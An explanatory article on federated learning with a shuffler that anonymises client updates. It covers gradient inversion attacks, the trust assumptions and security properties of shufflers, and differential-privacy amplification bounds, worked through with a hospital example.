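# Trusting a shuffler: privacy in federated learning when a third party permutes client updates before aggregation

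## What does the third party do in a round of federated learning?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations that hold it. Several clients, such as hospitals that want a shared diagnostic model, each use their own records to compute an improvement to the model, called an update, and send it to a central server. The server combines the updates and sends back a better model. The patient records never leave the hospitals, but an update can contain enough information for someone to reconstruct them. Some schemes therefore place a third party, the shuffler, between the clients and the server. The shuffler removes the senders' names and passes the updates on in random order, so the server can still combine them but its operator cannot tell which hospital sent which update.

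### A round without a shuffler

In a widely used survey of the field, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a typical training round into five steps. The server selects clients, sends them the current model, waits while each client computes an update on its own data, aggregates the updates, and changes the model accordingly. In the simplest case the aggregate is an average:

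Θₜ₊₁ = Θₜ − λ · (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Θₜ stands for the model's parameters in round t, u₁ to uₙ for the updates of the n clients, and λ for the learning rate, a small number that sets how far the model moves in one round. Each update in this formula is a gradient, which lists, for each parameter, how fast the model's error would grow if that parameter increased. In other versions, a client takes several training steps on its own and sends either the total change in its parameters or its whole local model.

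Suppose three hospitals train a small model that computes a severity score from two test results. The model multiplies the first result by a weight w₁ and the second by a weight w₂, then adds the two products and a constant b, the bias. Both weights start at 1 and the bias at 0. Each hospital uses one patient, and its error is half the square of the model's score minus the doctors' score. The gradient for the bias is that difference, and the gradient for each weight is the difference times the corresponding test result.

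| Hospital | Test results | Model's score | Doctors' score | Update (w₁, w₂, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 3 | 7 | 5 | (8, 6, 2) |
| B | 2 and 1 | 3 | 4 | (−2, −1, −1) |
| C | 6 and 2 | 8 | 6 | (12, 4, 2) |

The average of the three updates is (6, 3, 1). With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights move from 1 and 1 to 0.94 and 0.97, and the bias from 0 to −0.01.

### What an update reveals

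The server needs only the average, but in this plain version it receives every update separately. Hospital A's update is (8, 6, 2). Dividing the two weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the patient's test results, 8/2 = 4 and 6/2 = 3. The server also has the model it sent out, so it can compute the model's score of 7 and subtract the difference of 2 to get the doctors' score of 5, which completes the patient's record.

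The trick works on any linear layer, the part of a neural network that computes y = Wx + b from an input x. Raising a bias by a small amount raises the output by the same amount, while raising a weight raises the output by that amount times the input it multiplies. Xu, Cohn and Ohrimenko, in *Fingerprint Attack*, write the resulting relation for an error L as

∂L/∂W = ∂L/∂b · xᵀ

In words, the weight gradient is the bias gradient times the input. Unless the bias gradient is zero, one division recovers the input exactly.

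Clients rarely train on one example at a time, and averaging the gradients over a batch mixes the records together. If one hospital held all three patients and sent the average gradient (6, 3, 1), the same division would give test results of 6 and 3, which match none of the patients. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, show that the quotient is always a mixture of the inputs whose weights sum to one. Here the weights are 2/3, −1/3 and 2/3, each patient's share of the summed differences. With a single patient, the only weight is 1, so the division returns that patient's record exactly.

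This blurring is weak protection because a real network has many neurons, and they don't all respond to the same patients' records. In a common design called ReLU, a neuron passes on a signal only when its weighted input is positive, and a record that leaves the neuron off contributes nothing to its gradient. If only one patient's record in the batch turns a neuron on, the division again recovers that record exactly.

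Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, built an attack in which the server forces this to happen. The server gives many neurons the same weights but different biases, which divides the space of possible records into parallel slices. It then subtracts the suitably scaled gradients of neighbouring neurons to isolate the records in the slice between them. In later rounds, it divides the occupied slices further and uses an algebraic test to certify when a slice holds a single record. Against a client with 2,048 income records, all in one batch, the attack recovered every record within 11 rounds and had certified them all by the twelfth.

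That server has to tamper with the model. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, also tested an attack in which the server only watches. Their method recovers the examples that some neuron isolates and subtracts their contribution from the gradient. This isolates other examples, and the process repeats. From one round, the server recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the images in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. The attack works only if the network's first layer is fully connected (every input feeds every neuron) and uses ReLU, and if clients send the gradient of a single batch.

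In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) studied a watching server that searches for an image whose gradient matches the one it received. They judge reconstruction improbable for modern, performance-optimised image models, even when the client trains on one image at a time. This is compatible with the cascading attack's success, because the models they tested do not begin with the fully connected ReLU layer that attack exploits. Hospitals jointly training a current image model on scans probably face less danger than the best-known attacks suggest, but the result offers little reassurance to hospitals training on tables of test results, where fully connected networks are common.

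Valadi and colleagues report that the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection considered this kind of risk in a pilot where two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The authority concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that such an attack could expose, and the project ended without an extension.

### The same round with a shuffler

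The hospitals compute the same updates but send them to the shuffler instead of the server. The shuffler waits for all the updates, removes the hospitals' names and forwards the updates in a random order that it keeps secret. The server might receive (12, 4, 2), then (8, 6, 2), then (−2, −1, −1), with no indication of which hospital sent each one.

The training does not suffer, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. For the first weight, (12 + 8 − 2)/3 is 6, just as (8 − 2 + 12)/3 was, and the other two parameters again average 3 and 1. If p denotes the permutation, the general statement is

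(uₚ₍₁₎ + uₚ₍₂₎ + … + uₚ₍ₙ₎) / n = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

The new model is therefore identical to the one the server would have computed without the shuffler. Many systems weight each client's update by the size of its data set, but the server cannot look up the weight of an anonymous update. The client can instead multiply its update by the weight before sending it. Attaching the weight as a separate number would be a poor choice, since an exact patient count alone could identify the hospital.

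The server no longer knows which hospital sent each update, but it can still read the contents. It can divide 12 and 4 by 2 and learn that some patient had test results of 6 and 2. If nothing else distinguishes the three hospitals, the server has a one-in-three chance of naming the right one. If the record points to a disease that only hospital C treats, the server can tell that the update came from C.

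The idea of such an intermediary predates federated learning. *Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms* (Chaum, 1981) proposed a computer called a mix to hide who writes to whom. A mix takes in encrypted messages of equal size, removes a layer of encryption from each, and sends them out in sorted batches, so their output order does not reveal the order in which they arrived. Several mixes can form a chain, or mix network, in which any one mix is enough to hide which incoming message matches which outgoing one.

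Twenty-five years later, Ishai, Kushilevitz and colleagues (2006) showed in *Cryptography from Anonymity* that parties who already have an anonymous channel can use it to compute on private inputs. Each party splits its input into random-looking pieces, and the channel then mixes everyone's pieces together. Today's shuffling schemes descend from their protocol for adding up private values.

Federated learning borrowed its shuffler design from Google's *PROCHLO* (Bittau, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017), which was designed to collect statistics about how people use software without building a database of individuals. It splits the work into three stages: encode, shuffle and analyse. An encoder on the user's device trims the data, breaks it into fragments or adds noise, and encrypts the result. The shuffler strips arrival times and network addresses, gathers reports for perhaps a day, and reorders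 them. It can also discard kinds of report that are too rare to be anonymous. The analyser then decrypts the remaining reports and computes the statistics. *DP-Cryptography* (2020) describes the shuffler as an anonymous channel of the sort Chaum first proposed. In federated learning, the client does the encoding, the update takes the place of the report, and the server is the analyser.

### Adversaries and the size of the crowd

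Whether this arrangement protects a hospital depends on how the other parties behave. *How to Securely Shuffle?* (Damie, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) defines the usual terms. A semi-honest party, which much of the literature calls honest-but-curious, follows the protocol but tries to infer private information from what it sees. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol. The watching server described by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi is semi-honest, while the server in the attack of Diana and colleagues is malicious because it plants its own parameters. Clients can also be either, and a hospital that submits a fabricated update is malicious even if it has no interest in anyone's records.

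Collusion means that two or more parties pool what they know outside the protocol. Security analyses usually make the cautious assumption that all corrupted parties act as one adversary. In the example, if the shuffler tells the server "the first one came from C", shuffling no longer hides who sent that update, even if both had followed every prescribed step until then.

The number of clients also matters, and it differs greatly between the two forms of federated learning. Cross-silo training typically involves 2 to 100 institutions, according to Avent and colleagues. They are nearly always available and may take part in every round. Cross-device training uses phones or other devices, of which there may be up to ten billion. The server selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 for each round, and any one device will probably take part only once. Google has used cross-device training for parts of its Gboard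 keyboard, and Apple has used it for its QuickType keyboard.

The hospitals are a cross-silo case, which is harder for a shuffler because there are few clients to hide an update among. Shuffling gives an update from one of three hospitals very little protection compared with an update from one of 5,000 phones. Bittau and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling has limited value for small data sets. Their remedy is to wait until the batch is large enough, which a consortium with three members cannot do. The hospitals also take part in round after round, which gives the server repeated chances to recognise them.

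### Why reordering alone gives no formal guarantee

Counting possible senders is an informal measure of privacy, and it says nothing about what the server may know already. The standard formal measure is differential privacy (DP), a bound on how much one participant's data can change the distribution of what anyone observes. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one entry, and for any set S of possible outcomes,

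Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. One entry can make an outcome at most about 11 per cent likelier at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and about 148 times as likely at ε = 5, which is a weak guarantee. The parameter δ allows a small margin by which the bound may fail. According to Damie and colleagues, the usual advice for strong privacy is to keep ε below 1 and δ below one divided by the number of entries. An entry can be one patient's record or everything that one client holds. Counting everything a client holds as one entry gives the stronger guarantee, because the bound must then cover all of a hospital's records together.

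A bare permutation adds no noise and gives no DP guarantee, because it randomizes only the order of the updates and DP needs randomness that masks what a participant contributed. In the example, let S be the set of all batches that contain the update (8, 6, 2). With hospital A's patient in the data, the server receives a batch in S with probability 1, whatever order the shuffler picks. If a patient whose test results are 5 and 3 replaces that patient, the probability drops to 0. The inequality then becomes 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which holds only if δ is 1, whatever the value of ε, and a δ of 1 permits any disclosure.

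Someone therefore has to add noise, and the two basic options are central and local DP. In central DP, a trusted party collects the exact updates, limits the size of each, and adds noise once to the aggregate. In federated learning that party would normally be the server, so the hospitals would have to trust the party they were worried about. In local DP, each client randomises its own update before sending it. The guarantee takes the same form, with one client's possible inputs x and x′ in place of D and D′, and the local privacy level ε₀ measures its strength. The guarantee holds even if every other party is corrupt.

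This independence makes local DP less accurate. A trusted party can add noise with standard deviation σ once, to the sum of 100 updates. If each of the 100 clients instead adds independent noise of that size, the noise in the sum has standard deviation 10σ, because it grows with the square root of the number of clients. Google had this problem with RAPPOR, the local-DP system it ran in Chrome before Prochlo. Bittau and colleagues report that among a billion reports, a signal common to as many as a million could go unnoticed.

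The shuffler has formal value in an arrangement between these two. Each hospital adds a moderate amount of noise, enough for some local privacy level ε₀, and the shuffler permutes the noisy updates. If many honest clients take part and the permutation stays secret from the server, a theorem known as privacy amplification by shuffling gives the whole batch a shuffled privacy level ε that can be much smaller than ε₀.

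## What exactly must be trusted about the shuffler?

The amplification theorem assumes a shuffler that permutes the updates and reveals nothing about the order. In practice a shuffler is a computer that some organisation runs, and the hospitals have to rely on that organisation for six separate things:

- It keeps the permutation secret, and goes on doing so. If it stores the order, a break-in or a court order could expose the senders years after the round.
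- It strips metadata. An arrival time or a network address can identify a hospital as well as a name does.
- It does not read the updates. The shuffler can see where each one came from, so if it could also read them, it would know everything the hospitals wanted to keep from the server.
- It delivers every update unaltered and adds none of its own.
- It waits until the batch is large enough to hide an update in.
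- It does not collude with the server.

A shuffler can meet some of these demands and fail others. For example, it could lose an update but keep the order secret, or deliver every update correctly and later reveal the order to the server.

### Four properties of a secure shuffler

Many papers on shuffling treat the shuffler as a black box. Damie and colleagues compared 26 protocols that could serve as the shuffler and found that even anonymity had no standard formal definition. They proposed four properties: anonymity, correctness, resistance to sender disruption and resistance to server disruption.

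A shuffler provides anonymity if, for every message m in its output, every adversary A under consideration and any two honest clients P and P′,

|Pr[P sent m | V(A)] − Pr[P′ sent m | V(A)]| < f(λ)

V(A) is everything the adversary sees. The security parameter λ sets the strength of the cryptography, including the length of its keys, and f(λ) shrinks so fast as λ grows that it makes no practical difference. The condition means that nothing the adversary sees makes one honest client more likely than another to have sent a given update. If all three hospitals are honest, each has a 1/3 probability of having sent it. If hospital B works with the server, they can exclude B's update, and A and C each have a 1/2 probability of having sent either of the remaining two.

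Correctness concerns delivery. With S for the shuffler, the condition is

Pr[S(m₁, …, mₙ) = π(m₁, …, mₙ) for some permutation π] ≥ 1 − f(λ)

Correctness means that in every run that finishes, the server almost certainly receives exactly the messages that the clients sent, in some order. This rules out censoring messages, tampering with them or injecting extra ones. If the shuffler dropped hospital B's update in the earlier example, the average would change from (6, 3, 1) to (10, 5, 2), and the model would learn only from the other two hospitals' patients. A shuffler that left the order unchanged would still be correct, since that is also a permutation, so Damie and colleagues call a shuffler secure only if it also provides anonymity.

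Resistance to sender disruption means that malicious clients cannot abort the round by sending malformed data or nothing at all. Resistance to server disruption means that a malicious shuffling server cannot abort it either. Damie and colleagues consider both properties desirable but not part of the definition. Cross-device training needs resistance to sender disruption because phones often lose their connections, whereas a few hospitals can usually rely on one another to stay online. A lone shuffler can always stop a round by going offline.

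These properties do not cover all six demands. Anonymity covers the secret permutation and the metadata, and correctness covers delivery. Whether the shuffler may read the updates depends on who the adversary A is. If A is the server alone, a shuffler that reads every update in plain text can still satisfy the definition of anonymity. If A is the shuffler, which knows the senders, it must be unable to read the updates. If A is the server and the shuffler together, any shuffler that knows its own permutation fails the definition.

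None of the properties sets a minimum batch size. A batch with only one honest client trivially satisfies the definition of anonymity because there is no second honest client to compare, yet the adversary can still link that client to its update. Damie and colleagues advise against releasing batches that are too small, but each scheme's designers must choose the limit.

### What weakens anonymity in practice

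The definition of anonymity assumes that every message is a random string, but an update can reveal its sender, for example when only one hospital treats a disease. Damie and colleagues leave it to the protocol around the shuffler to ensure that messages do not reveal their senders. This is probably the most serious of the five weaknesses they list for federated learning.

Metadata matters less here than in most uses of anonymous messaging. In all but one of the surveyed protocols, someone watching the network can see how many messages each client sends and how long they are, but in basic federated learning every client sends one update with the same number of parameters. Hiding the traffic pattern as well would require each client to send about as much data as the whole batch contains.

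An adversary can also weaken privacy by reducing the number of messages that are shuffled together. In a trickle attack, it holds back every message except one, so whoever receives the batch knows whose message it is. A malicious shuffler can do this directly, and an outsider can get a similar effect by blocking some clients' network traffic. Requiring complete delivery therefore protects privacy as well as accuracy.

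Some protocols save effort by drawing the permutation from a distribution that is not quite uniform, so some clients are more likely than others to have sent a given update. Damie and colleagues report that some privacy results still hold when the shuffle is slightly imperfect. Deliberate attacks remain a weakness. In an intersection attack, the adversary looks for what the batches have in common across several rounds in which a particular client took part.

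### Who sees what when clients encrypt their updates

Encryption can enforce one of the six demands, that the shuffler does not read the updates. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *FLAME*, describe a round of federated learning that works this way:

1. The server publishes a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message, and keeps the private key, which it needs to decrypt one.
2. The server sends the current model to the shuffler, which distributes it to the clients.
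3. Each client computes its update, limits every value to a fixed range from −C to C, rescales the values to lie between 0 and 1, and adds noise.
4. The client encrypts the noisy values with the server's public key and sends them to the shuffler.
5. The shuffler permutes the encrypted updates and forwards them.
6. The server decrypts them, averages them, reverses the rescaling and changes the model.

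The shuffler knows which encrypted update came from hospital A but cannot read it, while the server can read a noisy version of the update but does not know that it came from A. Linking the hospital to the contents requires information from both parties.

This division fails if the server intercepts an update on its way from hospital A to the shuffler, because the server holds the private key and could decrypt it. Bittau and colleagues prevent this in Prochlo with nested encryption. The client encrypts its report for the analyser and then encrypts the result again for the shuffler. The shuffler removes the outer layer before forwarding, so an eavesdropper cannot simply match the messages that leave with those that arrived.

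The clients also need the right keys. If they received the server's key through the shuffler, a malicious shuffler could substitute its own key, read every update and encrypt it again for the server. Prochlo's client software contains the keys of a specific shuffler and analyser. Users express their trust in both by installing the software, but its publisher in effect chooses the shuffler.

Encryption does not stop a shuffler from dropping messages. Because the server's key is public, the shuffler can also invent updates, encrypt them and add them to the batch.

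Encryption also doesn't always cover the whole update. In one version of FLAME, each client sends only its largest values, and the shuffler can see their positions in the update. These positions depend on the client's data and may reveal something about it. Liu and colleagues therefore let clients give up some accuracy to make the choice of positions less revealing.

As Damie and colleagues point out, any practical shuffler needs encrypted channels, so its differential privacy guarantee holds only against adversaries who lack the computing power to break the encryption.

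### Three grades of trust

The protection clients need depends on how badly the shuffler might behave. Athanasiou, Jung and Palamidessi (2026) distinguish three cases in *Protection Against Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*.

A fully trusted shuffler may receive the updates in plain text, and the scheme does not have to check its work. Athanasiou and colleagues describe full trust as the typical assumption in the literature. A semi-honest shuffler must not see the contents of the updates, so they have to be encrypted.

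A partially malicious shuffler is a mix network in which all but one of the servers may deviate from the protocol in any way. Each server removes its layer of encryption and supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the server passed on the messages it received without altering any, and reveals nothing else.

These proofs can show that the outgoing messages are a permutation of the incoming ones, but not that the server chose the permutation at random. A malicious server could leave the order unchanged and still produce a valid proof. At least one server in the chain therefore has to be honest.

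Trusting the shuffler less also means sending more data and spending more time on processing. Athanasiou and colleagues propose a defence that breaks every parameter into bits before shuffling. In their test with ten clients and a standard image model, each client had to send 1.81 times as much data as in ordinary federated learning if the shuffler was semi-honest. A fully trusted shuffler can accept a compressed version, which lowered the factor to 1.03. Supplying a proof for every parameter would be too slow. They suggest using proofs for a selection of parameters as traps, so that a server that tampers with the data risks detection.

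### Why trust a shuffler more than the server?

If the hospitals need an honest party anyway, they could look for an honest server and use central DP, which would give them a more accurate model.

Athanasiou and colleagues reply that permuting is a simple operation that several parties can perform in turn, whereas aggregation is hard to divide without heavy computation. In cross-silo training, for example, each hospital could run one server in the chain. Each would then know that at least one permutation, its own, was random and secret, and by their account it would not have to trust anyone else.

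Hospital A's server can hide A's update only among those of other honest clients. If B and C both collude with the aggregation server, they can set their own updates aside, and the one that remains is A's. Hospital A still gains independence from any outside organisation, and it keeps some anonymity as long as one other hospital is honest.

The reply also works only if several parties actually share the shuffling. A single intermediary is a mix network with one node, as Damie and colleagues note, and it gains nothing from having a task that would be easy to divide. The case for using one is that knowledge is split between two organisations, so a thief or a dishonest employee would have to get into both to connect the hospitals with their updates.

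The case for trusting a shuffler is weakest when one company runs both the shuffler and the aggregator. Damie and colleagues consider a company that trains a smartphone keyboard with tens of millions of users and does not want to involve a third party. They count it as having one independent server, because servers are independent only if separate entities, such as two research institutions, control them. Under this definition, ten hospitals that each run a shuffling server have ten independent servers.

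None of the surveyed protocols meets all the keyboard company's requirements. The closest ones run the shuffler in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area meant to hide its data and code from the machine's owner. Users then have to trust the hardware manufacturer. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026) also puts the shuffler in a TEE inside a single server, with the data collector outside the TEE.

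Paying an outside firm to run the shuffler is better than running it in-house, but it is hard to say by how much. *RAIN* (2026), a scheme in which two servers share the shuffling and aggregation, suggests that a cloud provider could work with an independent auditor. An auditor has a reputation to lose, and a contract can make collusion expensive. But if the company chooses the firm, pays it and can replace it, the firm has a reason to please the company. Clients cannot detect collusion, because it need not change any message or the resulting model. They would rely mainly on law and reputation, which could equally support a promise by the company itself not to inspect the updates.

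### What three schemes assume

Published schemes differ in what they require of the shuffler. In FLAME, it permutes noisy updates. *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi, 2025) covers statistics outside federated learning, such as the popularity and average rating of films. In its protocol, clients encrypt their true data without adding noise, and the shuffler supplies the randomness. *IntraShuffler* (Riya, Kotevska and Sun, 2026) covers federated learning in which each client chooses its own local privacy level and the server gives less noisy updates more weight.

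| | Liu and colleagues | Murakami and colleagues | Riya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffler | Does not collude with the server | Semi-honest and does not collude with the server | Trusted and does not collude with the server |
| Source of the noise | Clients | Shuffler | Clients |
| Tasks besides permuting | Distributes the model; in some versions adds dummy values | Discards some data at random and adds dummy values | Groups updates by privacy level and enforces a minimum group size |
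| Outside the guarantee | Collusion between shuffler and server; broken encryption | Collusion between shuffler and server; either one deviating from the protocol | Collusion between shuffler and server; poisoning, protocol deviation, side-channel attacks and collusion by clients |

Clients using FLAME have to trust the shuffler and the server not to collude. If the two do collude, the protection falls back to local DP. Liu and colleagues describe FLAME as offering strong privacy without any trusted party, but this is true only in the sense that no party sees everything. In some versions of FLAME, each client sends only a sample of its parameters, and the shuffler adds dummy values until every parameter has the same number of entries. The proof of the stronger privacy level depends on this padding, so the clients must also trust the shuffler to do it properly.

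Murakami and colleagues go further in this direction to deal with dishonest clients. Their threat model allows clients to collude with the server or submit false data, and moving the noise to the shuffler removes much of their influence. But honest clients then have no noise of their own to protect them. Murakami and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol cannot provide DP if the shuffler leaks the clients' data or does not shuffle. They suggest a legally binding contract, a TEE, or a cryptographic computation shared among several parties as remedies, and leave the two technical ones to future work.

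All three schemes go against the advice of Damie and colleagues, who warn against adding tasks to the shuffler because many existing secure shufflers can only permute. The added tasks also weaken the argument that a shuffler is easier to trust than a server because its work is simple and easy to divide. A chain of servers can permute messages in turn without any single server having access to the final order. If the shuffler also has to generate noise or sort clients by privacy level, the designers must show that the parties can divide that work safely too.

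Riya and colleagues argue that a malicious shuffler acting alone could learn little from the noisy updates because it does not know the model's architecture or the clients' data distributions and has no historical data to compare the updates with. This assumption is fragile because in FLAME the shuffler distributes the model, and in any scheme a single client could tell it the architecture. A shuffler with suitable historical data would be in the same position as the server in their experiments without shuffling, except that it would also know every sender's name. In those experiments the server inferred broad characteristics of the clients' data, such as whether a household was mainly active by day or by night, with an accuracy of 0.78.

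## How much privacy does shuffling add to noisy updates?

The simplest case is a yes/no answer. Suppose each of 10,000 clients records whether its latest patient returned to hospital within a month, and the server estimates how many did. The clients use randomised response. For a local privacy level of ε₀ = 1, each client sends its true answer with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73, and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" is then about 2.7 times as likely from a client whose true answer is yes as from one whose true answer is no, which is the largest ratio that ε₀ = 1 allows.

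After shuffling, the server can learn only the number of yeses from the answers. If one client's true answer changes from no to yes, the expected number rises by 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. The random lies make the number vary with a standard deviation of about 44, so this change is almost impossible to notice. For δ = 10⁻⁶, a normal approximation gives a shuffled privacy level ε of about 0.035. One client's answer can then make an outcome only about 4 per cent more likely, compared with 172 per cent without the shuffler. The server can still correct for the lies and estimate the number of returning patients to within about 100.

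This gain depends on δ being greater than zero. When every true answer is no, the probability that every client reports no is 2.7 times what it would be if one client's true answer were yes. Shuffling doesn't change that ratio, so it cannot lower ε if the guarantee must cover every outcome. When δ is above zero, the guarantee need not cover outcomes that are rare enough, and with many clients this one is extremely rare. But the probability that all clients report no is 0.39 with three clients and 0.04 with ten, and it first falls below one in a million at 45. At δ = 10⁻⁶, shuffling therefore adds practically nothing to the privacy of three or ten hospitals that answer in this way.

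### From yes/no answers to any noisy message

Three groups published theorems about this effect in 2019. Cheu, Smith and colleagues, in *Distributed Differential Privacy via Shuffling*, analysed yes/no answers and found that ε grows as e^(ε₀/2)/√n, leaving aside constants and a factor that depends on δ. Erlingsson, Feldman and colleagues, in *Amplification by Shuffling*, covered every local randomiser, meaning any procedure a client uses to add noise, but their bound grows as e^(3ε₀)/√n. Balle, Bell and colleagues, in *The Privacy Blanket of the Shuffle Model*, reduced this to e^(ε₀)/√n for the case where all clients use the same randomiser. The bounds differ greatly when each client adds little noise. At ε₀ = 4, their numerators are about 7, 163,000 and 55.

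Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020), in *Hiding Among the Clones*, proved that the best of these growth rates, e^(ε₀/2)/√n, holds for every randomiser. Their proof considers a server that knows every client's data except the target's, which it has narrowed to two possibilities, x and x′. The server tries to tell from the shuffled batch which is correct.

The definition of local DP limits how different two clients' messages can be. Whatever data another client holds, it sends any given message with at least e^(−ε₀) times the probability with which the target would send it if the target held x, and the same is true for x′. The other client's behaviour can therefore be described as a lottery:

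- With probability e^(−ε₀)/2, it sends a message drawn exactly as if it held x.
- With probability e^(−ε₀)/2, it sends a message drawn exactly as if it held x′.
- Otherwise, it sends a message from some other distribution that depends on its own data.

The client's messages have the same distribution as if it ran this lottery, though it doesn't actually run one. In the first two cases, its message is a clone of one the target might have sent. With 10,000 clients and ε₀ = 1, the other 9,999 produce about 3,680 clones on average, roughly half of each kind.

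The proof then assumes that the server can tell which messages are clones and of which kind, which is more than it could really know. The target's own message counts as one of them. Suppose the server finds *a* messages of the x kind and *b* of the x′ kind. These counts are *a*/*b* times as likely if the target holds x as if it holds x′. Typical counts might be *a* = 1,900 and *b* = 1,779, which give a ratio of 1.07. The server learns very little, because chance changes the number of clones of each kind by far more than the target's single message does.

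A second step tightens the bound. Local DP applies to the target too, so the messages it would send for x and for x′ also resemble each other. Any ε₀-DP randomiser, applied to two possible inputs, is equivalent to a randomised yes/no answer followed by further processing. With probability 2/(e^(ε₀) + 1), that answer is a fair coin toss that doesn't depend on the data. The message carries information only with the remaining probability, (e^(ε₀) − 1)/(e^(ε₀) + 1), which is 0.46 at ε₀ = 1.

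### The bound in numbers

Standard limits on how far random counts stray from their averages turn this argument into a formula. Feldman and colleagues show that the shuffled batch satisfies (ε, δ)-DP with

ε ≤ log(1 + ((e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1)) · (8√(e^ε₀ · log(4/δ))/√n + 8e^ε₀/n))

provided that

ε₀ ≤ log(n/(16 · log(2/δ)))

where log is the natural logarithm. For n = 10,000, ε₀ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the first fraction is 0.462, the term with the square roots is 0.514 and the last term is 0.002. The result is log(1 + 0.462 · 0.516), or about 0.21. The condition also holds, because the largest ε₀ it allows here is 3.76.

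The table gives the bound for other values at the same δ. A dash means that the condition fails.

| Clients | ε₀ = 1 | ε₀ = 2 | ε₀ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | – | – | – |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | – | – |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.50 | – |
| 100,000 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Designers can also use the table to find the local level they need for a target shuffled level. To reach a shuffled level of about 0.5, 1,000 clients need a local level of about 1, while 100,000 clients can use a level of nearly 4 and so add far less noise each. The theorem depends only on ε₀, so clients may round or compress their noisy messages without a new proof. When shuffling happens after the noise is added, as in federated learning, the theorem assumes that every client in the batch uses the same randomiser. The count n includes only clients that actually add their noise and keep it secret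 from the server.

Rearranged, the condition requires n · e^(−ε₀), roughly the expected number of clones, to be at least 16 · log(2/δ), which is 232 for δ = 10⁻⁶. At ε₀ = 1, 100 clients give only about 37 clones, and the theorem applies only with at least 632 clients. Adding more noise cannot make 100 clients enough, because even messages of pure noise would give at most 100 clones. The theorem therefore does not cover cross-silo training, which involves 2 to 100 institutions, at this δ.

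If the condition fails, this formula gives no guarantee, but the true privacy level may still be better than ε₀. To find the real limit, Feldman and colleagues computed exact values for shuffled yes/no answers. The gain disappeared abruptly at about log(1/δ) = n · e^(−ε₀)/2. For 100 clients and ε₀ = 1, the left side is 13.8 and the right side is 18.4, so some gain should remain. A direct calculation for yes/no answers gives an ε of about 0.5 if all the other clients' true answers are the same. At ε₀ = 2, the right side falls to 6.8 and the gain is gone. A consortium of 100 hospitals might therefore halve its ε if each adds a lot of noise, but a consortium of ten should not count on any gain.

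### What the newer bounds change

The closed formula is loose even where it applies. For 10,000 clients at ε₀ = 1, it gives 0.21, six times the 0.035 calculated above for yes/no answers. Most of the gap comes from simplifications made in deriving the formula. Directly calculating how well the server can distinguish the two clone counts, again with a normal approximation, gives about 0.05. Feldman and colleagues published code for this kind of numerical calculation, and designers should use it or something newer instead of the formula.

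Su, Cheng and Wang went further in *A Unified Framework and Efficient Computation for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (2025) by using the details of the particular randomiser. They build on the "privacy blanket" of Balle, Bell and colleagues, which is the part of the message distribution that is the same whatever data a client holds. In the yes/no example the blanket is the coin toss, so at ε₀ = 1 about 5,400 of the 10,000 answers do not depend on anyone's data. Su and colleagues proved that no other way of splitting up the randomiser, including the clone method, gives a tighter bound, and they wrote a fast algorithm to compute it. In their tests, ε was at least 10 per cent lower than with earlier methods, and up to 50 per cent lower when ε₀ was large and clients were few.

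They also warn about an error in a 2023 follow-up to the clone paper, which claimed that each client produces clones with probability 2/(e^(ε₀) + 1) instead of e^(−ε₀), almost twice as many when ε₀ is large. Its proof had to reconstruct the real batch from the clone counts, but the reconstruction could not determine whether a leftover message belonged to the target or to someone else. A correction published in October 2023 keeps the original general bound only for a restricted class of randomisers. Su and colleagues list several later papers that repeated the error, so any privacy level calculated with the "stronger clone" bound needs checking.

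A different gap concerned Gaussian noise, the usual choice in machine learning. Because the normal distribution has such thin tails, some very rare messages are enormously more likely under one input than under another. Gaussian noise therefore has no finite ε₀ unless the guarantee includes a δ, and the theorem above does not apply directly. Takagi and Liew (2026), in *Analysis of Shuffling Beyond Pure Local Differential Privacy*, avoid ε₀ altogether. For large n and a δ proportional to 1/n, they find

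ε ≈ (1/χ) · √(log n / n)

The shuffle index χ measures how well a randomiser's messages blend in with those of other clients. Suppose each client sends a number between 0 and 1 plus noise with a large standard deviation σ₀. Then χ is about σ₀ for Gaussian noise and about σ₀/√2 for Laplace noise. At the same accuracy, Gaussian noise therefore gives an ε about 30 per cent lower than Laplace noise after shuffling, even though its ε₀ is infinite. When σ₀ is small, χ shrinks exponentially and shuffling adds almost no privacy.

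These results make ε more precise, so designers can add less noise for the same guarantee. They do not help very small groups, because the values calculated above for ten or 100 yes/no answers measure what a server can actually learn from those answers, and no better proof could lower them.

### From one round to a whole training run

All these figures are for one batch, but training takes many rounds and a client that takes part repeatedly gives the server repeated evidence. The privacy losses add up. If each of T rounds satisfies (ε, δ)-DP, the whole run satisfies it with Tε and Tδ. When ε is small, the advanced composition theorem gives a better total, because chance evidence for and against the same conclusion partly cancels out. For any δ′ greater than zero, the total is at most

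ε · √(2T · log(1/δ′)) + T · ε · (e^ε − 1)

with a total δ of Tδ + δ′.

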